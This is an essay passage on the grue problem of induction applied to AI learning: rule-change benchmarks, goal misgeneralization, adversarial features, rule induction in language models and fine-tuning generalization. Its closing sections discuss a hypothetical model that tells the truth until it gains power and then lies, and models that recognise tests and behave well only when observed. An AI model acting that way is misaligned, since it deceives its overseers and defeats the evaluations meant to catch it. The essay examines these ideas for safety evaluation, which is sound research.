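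Change detection is the task closest to grue, and Opus 4.6 did no better on it than o3. An answer at the right frame or one frame early scores 1, an earlier answer scores 0, and a late answer earns partial credit. If the change comes at frame 20, for example, naming frame 40 scores about 0.71. Late answers never score below about 0.2, so an agent that always named a very late frame would score about 20 per cent no matter when the change occurred, which is roughly what the best models achieved.

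The task tests whether the agent knows the old rules well enough to notice when something breaks them. Because the agent learns from its instructions that a rule will change, the task does not test whether anyone would expect an unannounced switch.

### Why the models failed

Warrier and colleagues found that people and models explored differently. People reset every world at least once, and after a reset they often repeated much of what they had just done, as one would to isolate the effect of a single change. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also rarely waited to see what would happen if they did nothing.

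In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue square move, and concluded that the keys moved it in the reverse direction. Its notes from this stage list key presses and clicks but no waiting. In the recording that followed, the square moved although nobody had pressed anything. The model had observed the square only while pressing something, so it could not tell whether the keys moved the square or the square moved by itself. Waiting for a few steps would have shown which was true.

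The other weakness was in revising beliefs. Models often wrote that the test contradicted a rule they had learnt, then answered using the old rule anyway. This probably explains more of the low scores than a lack of observations does, because Claude 4 Sonnet's exploration triggered 82.5 per cent of the rules in the worlds' programs, against 92.5 per cent for people, yet it solved only about a quarter of the problems. Warrier and colleagues compared agents without changing how any of them explored, so they do not claim to have proved that either weakness caused the low scores.

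### How agents stand now

Agents have improved a great deal since those tests. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models tools for learning unfamiliar games. The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The tools replay everything that has happened so far and report each wrong prediction. The model can use the program to search for a plan before acting, and the tools stop the plan as soon as a prediction fails.

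On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the rules and the goal, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent with ordinary coding tools and 99.2 per cent with Schema. The score reflects how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it uses compared with people playing for the first time. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Current agents can therefore learn the rules of some unfamiliar worlds about as well as people do.

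Zeng and colleagues then removed the tools one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. Removing the tool that stops a plan after a failed prediction lowered the score the most, from 72.9 to 52.4 per cent. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. Agents without this tool spent 58 per cent of their actions on plans that had already produced a failed prediction.

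These games mainly test how well an agent discovers unknown rules, and they do not isolate the effect of changing a rule the agent has already learnt. Replaying past observations cannot distinguish green from grue before the switch, so the choice between them depends on the model's bias toward some programs over others.

### A search for rules that unify

A language model's preferences among programs come from its training, and nobody can inspect them directly, whereas the Apperception Engine's preferences are written into its definitions. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, designed it to search for a theory that would produce a given short sequence of sensor readings. A theory consists of starting facts, rules, and constraints specifying which facts exclude each other. A fact stays true from one step to the next unless an incompatible fact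 replaces it.

The theory must also be unified in four ways.

- A chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- Every predicate appears in a constraint, such as "everything is either on or off".
- The facts at each step satisfy all the constraints and any rules about what holds at a single step.
- Causal rules connect each step to the next, and they apply to all objects at all times.

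Rules cannot name a particular object or time. Among the theories that meet these conditions, the engine searches for the one with the smallest total number of starting facts and simple statements in its rules. For example, Evans and colleagues describe two sensors that each repeat the pattern on, on, off, out of step with each other. A theory with three hidden states per sensor has a total of 16. A theory in which the readings move around a ring of three cells, one of them unseen, has a total of 12, so the engine ranks it higher.

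We can apply the same definitions to an emerald that looks green at steps 1, 2 and 3, in a world where everything must be either green or blue.

| Theory | Starting facts | Rules | Cost | Colour at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | it is green | none | 1 | green |
| Green things turn blue | it is green | if green, then blue at the next step | 3 | refuted at step 2 |
| Countdown | it is green and in hidden state 1 | state 1 leads to state 2; state 2 leads to state 3; state 3 leads to blue | 8 | blue |

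The engine's rules cannot name a time, but it can make the same prediction as "everything turns blue at step 4" with a countdown, in which the emerald stays green through three hidden states and then turns blue. The conditions therefore allow a switch at *t*, but penalise it. In this design, each extra step of delay adds 2 to the theory's complexity penalty, though a theory that counted in binary would need far fewer rules for a long delay. The engine prefers "always green" as long as the emerald has only been green. If the emerald turns blue at step 4, the countdown explains the readings and "always green" no longer does.

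A change with a visible cause is much simpler to describe. If emeralds turn cloudy just before they turn blue, the rule "if cloudy, then blue at the next step" has a complexity of only 2 and covers every emerald at every time. The definitions exclude some patterns altogether. A theory has finitely many possible states, and each state determines the next, so its predictions must eventually repeat. No theory can therefore describe an emerald that changes colour after 1 step, then after 2 more, then after 4 more, with the gaps doubling forever.

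This gives a clear reason to prefer green, but only for an engine whose sensors report green and blue. If they reported "grue" and "bleen" instead, with the switch between steps 3 and 4, "always grue" would cost 1, and the engine would predict a blue emerald at step 4. Evans and colleagues accept that the user must supply the initial predicates and constraints. Without a constraint that on and off exclude each other, for instance, the engine could explain a flickering light with the rule that it is always both on and off.

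Within its chosen vocabulary, the design predicted short sequences much better than neural networks did and reached human level on a set of sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. Its accuracy fell when Evans and colleagues turned off any one of the conditions of unity.

### What a fair test has to separate

An agent can score low after a rule change because it failed to predict the change, failed to notice it, or noticed it but failed to recover. Only some of these failures are errors of inference.

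An agent can reasonably be expected to predict a change only if it has had some evidence about when changes come. Suppose a tester runs a hundred copies of the world with two keys and swaps the keys in just one. If nothing distinguishes that copy beforehand, an agent that expects the yellow key to go on working is right in the other 99. It has reasoned as well as it could, even though it fails at the swap and an agent that expected the swap would, by luck, have succeeded. A better test would let the agent experience many changes first, or give it a signal, before the tester asks it for the probability of a change. In ColorGrid, the probability that the goal colour will change at the next step is about 2 per cent.

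Tests of how quickly an agent notices a rule change should measure from when evidence of the change first appears, which may be later than the change itself. AutumnBench does this by counting from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. This method misses changes that only alter probabilities. If emeralds used to change colour on 2 per cent of nights and now do so on 50 per cent, nothing that happens on a single night is impossible under the old rate. Each night with a colour change multiplies the odds in favour of the new rate by 25, so a learner who started at a thousand to one against it should be convinced after three such nights in a row, but not after two. The test should also include runs in which the rules stay the same, without identifying them to the agent, because an agent that knows a change is coming may treat any surprise as the change.

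Recovery can be measured only if the agent can keep learning after the change. The Atari agents could not, so their scores don't measure recovery. The NovGrid agent had another 500,000 steps to learn. It would help to compare each agent with a new one that starts in the changed world. If the experienced agent takes longer to learn the new rule, its old knowledge is slowing its learning. The regret bounds for tracking the best predictor offer another standard, since they give the loss a learner should expect from a given number of switches.

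Two further comparisons can help show why an agent fails. The first is with an agent that already knows the rules. Warrier and colleagues gave a program full access to the rules of each AutumnBench world, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks, partly because it chose its actions at random when looking for a change and searched only a few steps ahead when planning. A learner can therefore lose points on AutumnBench for reasons unrelated to what it has inferred. The second comparison is with the same world without any change. Risukhin and colleagues used it to find that their follower's main difficulty was something other than the change.

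## What neural networks project when the data leave it open

A researcher can find out which of two rules a neural network has learnt by training it on examples that fit both and then testing it on a case where they disagree. Delfosse and colleagues ran such a test by stopping the opponent's paddle in *Pong*. If the examples gave no reason to choose one rule over the other, the choice came from the network's inductive bias.

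### A yellow line in a maze

In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line somewhere in a maze. Going to the yellow thing and going to the line earned the same reward throughout training. In the test, each maze contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agents reliably went to the gem, so they seemed to have learnt to seek the colour and ignore the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason. They built a simpler maze that cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that most of the agents had learnt something narrower than "colour". A digital image stores the strength of red, green and blue light in three channels, and yellow combines full red with full green.

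| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow line or gem | bright | bright | dark |
| red line | bright | dark | dark |
| green line | dark | bright | dark |

An agent can find the yellow line by looking for brightness in the red channel, the green channel or both, and training rewards all three methods equally. "Bright in the green channel" is a gruesome predicate, although it mentions no date, because it fits every training maze as well as "yellow" does but also applies to a green line.

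Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Most agents navigated well in both tests, so they had not simply failed to learn the task.

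The mazes' textured backgrounds were spread unevenly over the three channels, which may explain why red and green lines gave different results. With another 100 agents and plain black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results. These agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. Their channel preference, as measured by that choice, accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they preferred the gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learnt something about shape.

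Of the 512 agents that learnt to find a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A training procedure makes some rules more likely than others, and a single trained network is one draw from the resulting distribution, so we should be careful about saying that a type of network "prefers colour". The mazes were also tiny and their colours unusually pure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect that more complex agents may show a real preference between colour and shape.

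### Patterns that people cannot see

We can describe the maze agents' predicates in a few words, but some networks use patterns that people have no words for. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a change too slight for anyone to see led a network to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

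Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that many researchers were at least partly wrong to think that networks fooled by adversarial images had memorised accidents of their training images. The argument rests on two findings by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). First, networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, ordinary photographs. Second, when the researchers removed the patterns that people cannot recognise from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. These patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a photograph.

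Buckner connects these findings with Quine's idea that our sense of similarity evolved. The past usefulness of that sense is a practical reason to rely on it, but does not show that predicates outside it are unfit to project. Buckner suggests that networks might offer science a different starting point. For example, they may predict how proteins fold from patterns spread along a whole chain of amino acids, which nobody can take in at a glance.

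Whether these patterns are gruesome or merely unfamiliar seems to depend on which images come next. In ordinary photographs, including ones a network has never seen, the pattern it uses to identify gibbons appears with gibbons, so projecting the pattern to more such photographs would give good predictions. In an altered photograph, the pattern can appear without a gibbon, and the same projection fails. The pattern fits past photographs about as well as the animal's visible shape does, and the two give different answers only for altered photographs.

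Buckner adds a third possibility, that some of the patterns are artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, but it comes from the camera's lens, not the scene. In contrast, some birds' plumage looks dull to us but brightly patterned to animals with a fourth type of colour receptor, and those colours are real features of the bird. Buckner proposes three ways to distinguish artefacts from real features.

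- **Tracing causes:** researchers sort the patterns into types and find out which design choices in a network produce each type.
- **Triangulation:** they train many different networks on the same data. A pattern that all of them use is less likely to be an artefact of one design.
- **Intervention:** they check whether changing the feature changes anything else. Removing a lens flare does not move the sun.

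Some evidence of the second kind already exists. Images made to fool one network often fool others with different designs and training data, and even produce the same wrong label. But as Buckner notes, triangulation works only if researchers know which design choices to vary. Intervention is hard to apply to photographs, because redrawing a panda's outline doesn't change the animal either. It makes more sense for proteins, where a chemist could try to alter a pattern and see whether the molecule folds differently. None of these methods would help with a switch date, because before *t* every network and every intervention would give the same results for green as for grue.

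### How language models learn rules from examples

Language models learn from human-written text, so one might expect them to share more of our biases. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested this with a task from an earlier study of people. The learner sees a few objects, such as a small blue circle and a large green triangle, and has to say which of them are "wudsy". It then sees the correct answers before moving on to the next of 25 sets. Some of the 112 rules for what counts as wudsy concerned only an object's own features, such as "blue or small, but not both". Others compared the object with the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

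The table shows how often learners were right in the last quarter of the task.

| Learner | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |

The language models that Loo and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but they did about as well as people. Over four experiments, they fitted people's answers at least as well as the best existing model, a Bayesian one with words like "and", "or" and "not" built in.

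A learner can give the right labels without having the right rule. Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time, and its labels agreed with the stated rule about 96 per cent of the time. For rules about an object's own features, GPT-4's final rule fitted all the labels in only 44 per cent of cases, against 82 per cent for the Bayesian model. When the true rule was "blue circles", for example, GPT-4 ended with "large and blue", which fitted 85 per cent of the labels. For rules that compare objects, GPT-4 never reached the true rule, while the Bayesian model did so in 23 per cent of cases.

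Even the Bayesian model sometimes learned a rule that was only almost right. In one case, everything was wudsy except circles that were not blue. Both learners learned the rule that an object is wudsy if it is not a circle, which matched 93 per cent of the labels and was wrong only for blue circles. We don't know how often people do the same, because the earlier study found that their descriptions were usually much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be following.

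In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue from Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus" that a high score on a fixed set of cases does not by itself show that a model has grasped a concept, because no finite record of use determines a unique rule. They propose testing whether models can extend a rule to new domains, with tasks that require abstraction and recursion (applying a rule to its own results). Such tests would rule out many more wrong rules, though any finite set of tasks still leaves some.

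Another approach is to train a model in what probability to assign each answer. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this in four steps.

1. A language model writes a short scenario with some questions. For example, a player wins most of a series of matches but loses one, and the question is how strong the player is.
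2. A language model turns the scenario into a probabilistic program, which states how probable each hidden fact is at the start and how the observations depend on it.
3. A standard algorithm works out the posterior probability of every possible answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune a small language model, which means training it further, until it gives similar probabilities.

They produced more than 10,000 scenarios. On sports scenarios with patterns of results that the model had not seen in training, its answers came to match people's judgements much better. R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's answers account for, rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Probabilistic programs from an earlier project scored 0.77. Training on sports alone also reduced errors in medical scenarios. A model that learnt only the average answer, without the spread of probabilities around it, improved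 less.

This training gives the model a prior as well as a skill, because each program has to specify what is probable before any observations. If every program allowed for a sudden change at *t*, the fine-tuned model would presumably learn to predict one. The agreement with people shows that the programs contained roughly the assumptions people make about sport. Those assumptions came from the language model that wrote the programs.

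### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than anyone intended. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds then acted as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. They also found that some fine-tuned models behaved differently depending on the date.

The training examples fitted at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer as a person of the 19th century would". Most people learning such a list would probably adopt the first. There is also a case for the second, since a 19th-century writer would have had a single reason for using all of those names, and in the text language models are trained on, old bird names appear mainly in old books. The model's bias seems to come from which things appear together in text. A reader who knew this might have guessed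 that the training would affect answers on subjects other than birds, but it would have been hard to predict how widely.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to predict this. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that one can describe briefly, such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user. They fine-tuned five models to show a persona on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often it appeared on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple formula:

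Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0 and 84 per cent into 1. α and β have to be measured for each pair of subjects. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, for example, the formula would give these predictions.

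| Unsafe answers on the trained subject | Predicted unsafe answers on the other subject |
|---|---|
| 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 84% | 31% |
| 98% | 51% |

The formula fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main test, with an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread only by weakening the original lesson. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and changing which layers were trained had a larger effect. For unsafe advice, β was lower when only the last three layers were trained than when only the first three were, in 48 of 50 comparisons. Flattery, however, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers were trained.

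Mukherjee and colleagues also used four of the models to predict the fifth. The predictions were very good for flattery (median R² of 0.94) but less good for unsafe advice (0.67). The formula is useful for a new model or training run only if someone has already measured the spread between the same two subjects in other models.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a case closer in form to grue. All of a model's training examples began with the same instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the model learnt a habit, such as mentioning goblins. The examples fitted both "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins after this instruction". Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on every combination of 15 instructions and four habits, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They compared how often each one showed its habit after its training instruction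 and after other instructions.

The habit spread widely after fine-tuning with some instructions and hardly at all with others. To predict how far it would spread, Zhao and colleagues compared the network's internal activity under each instruction with its activity under no special instruction, before any fine-tuning. The more the two differed, the less the habit spread beyond the instruction used in training. The correlations were 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that the model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every instruction, so a habit spreads everywhere if fine-tuning changes that persona.

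They tested this explanation by intervening on an instruction that told the model to be playful. Before teaching the model a habit, they trained it to answer ordinary text in much the same way with this instruction as without it. The gap between how often the model flattered users after the playful instruction and after other instructions fell from 26 to 5.6 percentage points. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, although both models are small.

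Both teams were, in effect, looking for overhypotheses about fine-tuning. They observed how fine-tuning had generalized in many networks and used this to predict how it would generalize in the next one.

### Arvan's argument about tests

The philosopher Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, argues that no amount of such evidence can show that a language model is safe. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learnt. The first is to tell people the truth. The second is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything that researchers could observe before that date fits both rules. (The date has since passed without any model gaining such power, but a later one would serve as well.)

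The article does not mention Goodman, but Arvan's longer paper in *AI & Society* does, and it applies the new riddle, along with Kripke's puzzle, to language models.

1. Researchers have to work out what a model has learnt from a finite number of observations of its answers and its internal activity.
2. For every rule that agrees with human values, there are infinitely many others that match it so far and depart from it later.
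3. The observations therefore cannot show which rule the model has learnt.
4. A harmful rule is always far more probable than a harmless one.

The first three steps apply Goodman's argument to a model instead of emeralds, and they seem right. The fourth does not follow from them, because infinitely many hypotheses can have a combined probability no higher than that of a single rival, as the grue hypotheses do under Solomonoff's prior. Arvan would need to show that training gives most of the weight to the harmful rules, and he cannot show this by counting the rules.

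Critics reply that the argument would defeat all induction. A bridge that has stood for fifty years fits the rule "stands until noon tomorrow, then falls" and infinitely many others like it, but this is no reason to think it will probably fall. The same problem applies to Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI as societies control people, with police, armies and social incentives. The evidence that incentives work is also finite, and it fits the rule that a model responds to them until some later date and then stops.

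Even if we can reasonably expect simple laws in nature, a trained network can learn very complicated rules, and the evidence on whether it favours simple ones is mixed. The maze agents chose between colour channels almost arbitrarily. But Di Langosco and colleagues also studied a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learnt to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough for the agent to learn to go to it, although countless stranger rules also fitted the new examples.

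### Models that can recognise a test

The comparison with bridges is weak because a bridge holds up no better while engineers are inspecting it, whereas Arvan says that language models can detect when researchers are testing them and give the answers that seem likely to satisfy the researchers. If so, a model's good behaviour is not observation-independent, because learning that it behaved well makes it more likely that it was being tested. The tests are then a biased sample, like emeralds from a dealer who takes bets on their colour, and the ordinary reasons for projecting from a sample do not apply.

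How much this matters depends on how reliably the model recognises tests. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, and each of 1,000 tests gives it a separate chance to make a mistake.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 |

A model that always behaves well is certain to pass, so a perfect record in the first row makes the harmful rule about 23,000 times less probable relative to the harmless one. In the second row the factor is less than three, and in the last row the tests provide no evidence. Researchers can improve their evidence by disguising the tests, which may help more than adding thousands of obvious ones.

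Researchers also have an advantage over people waiting to see what colour emeralds are at *t*, because they can give a model a false date and see what it does. A network whose weights no longer change has no internal clock, so it can start lying on a certain date only if something in its input indicates that the date has come. This method works only if the model treats the false date as real, so it too depends on how well the model recognises tests.

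Some conditions are much harder to imitate than a date. Arvan points out that no safety test has given a language model real power over humanity, and that researchers can only simulate that situation and hope the results carry over. If a model could always tell the simulation from the real situation, its answers in the simulation would be no evidence against a rule that applies only in the real one. Researchers would have to rely on other evidence, such as how similar training has affected other models, and each inference from that evidence would need its own reason for projecting one rule rather than another.
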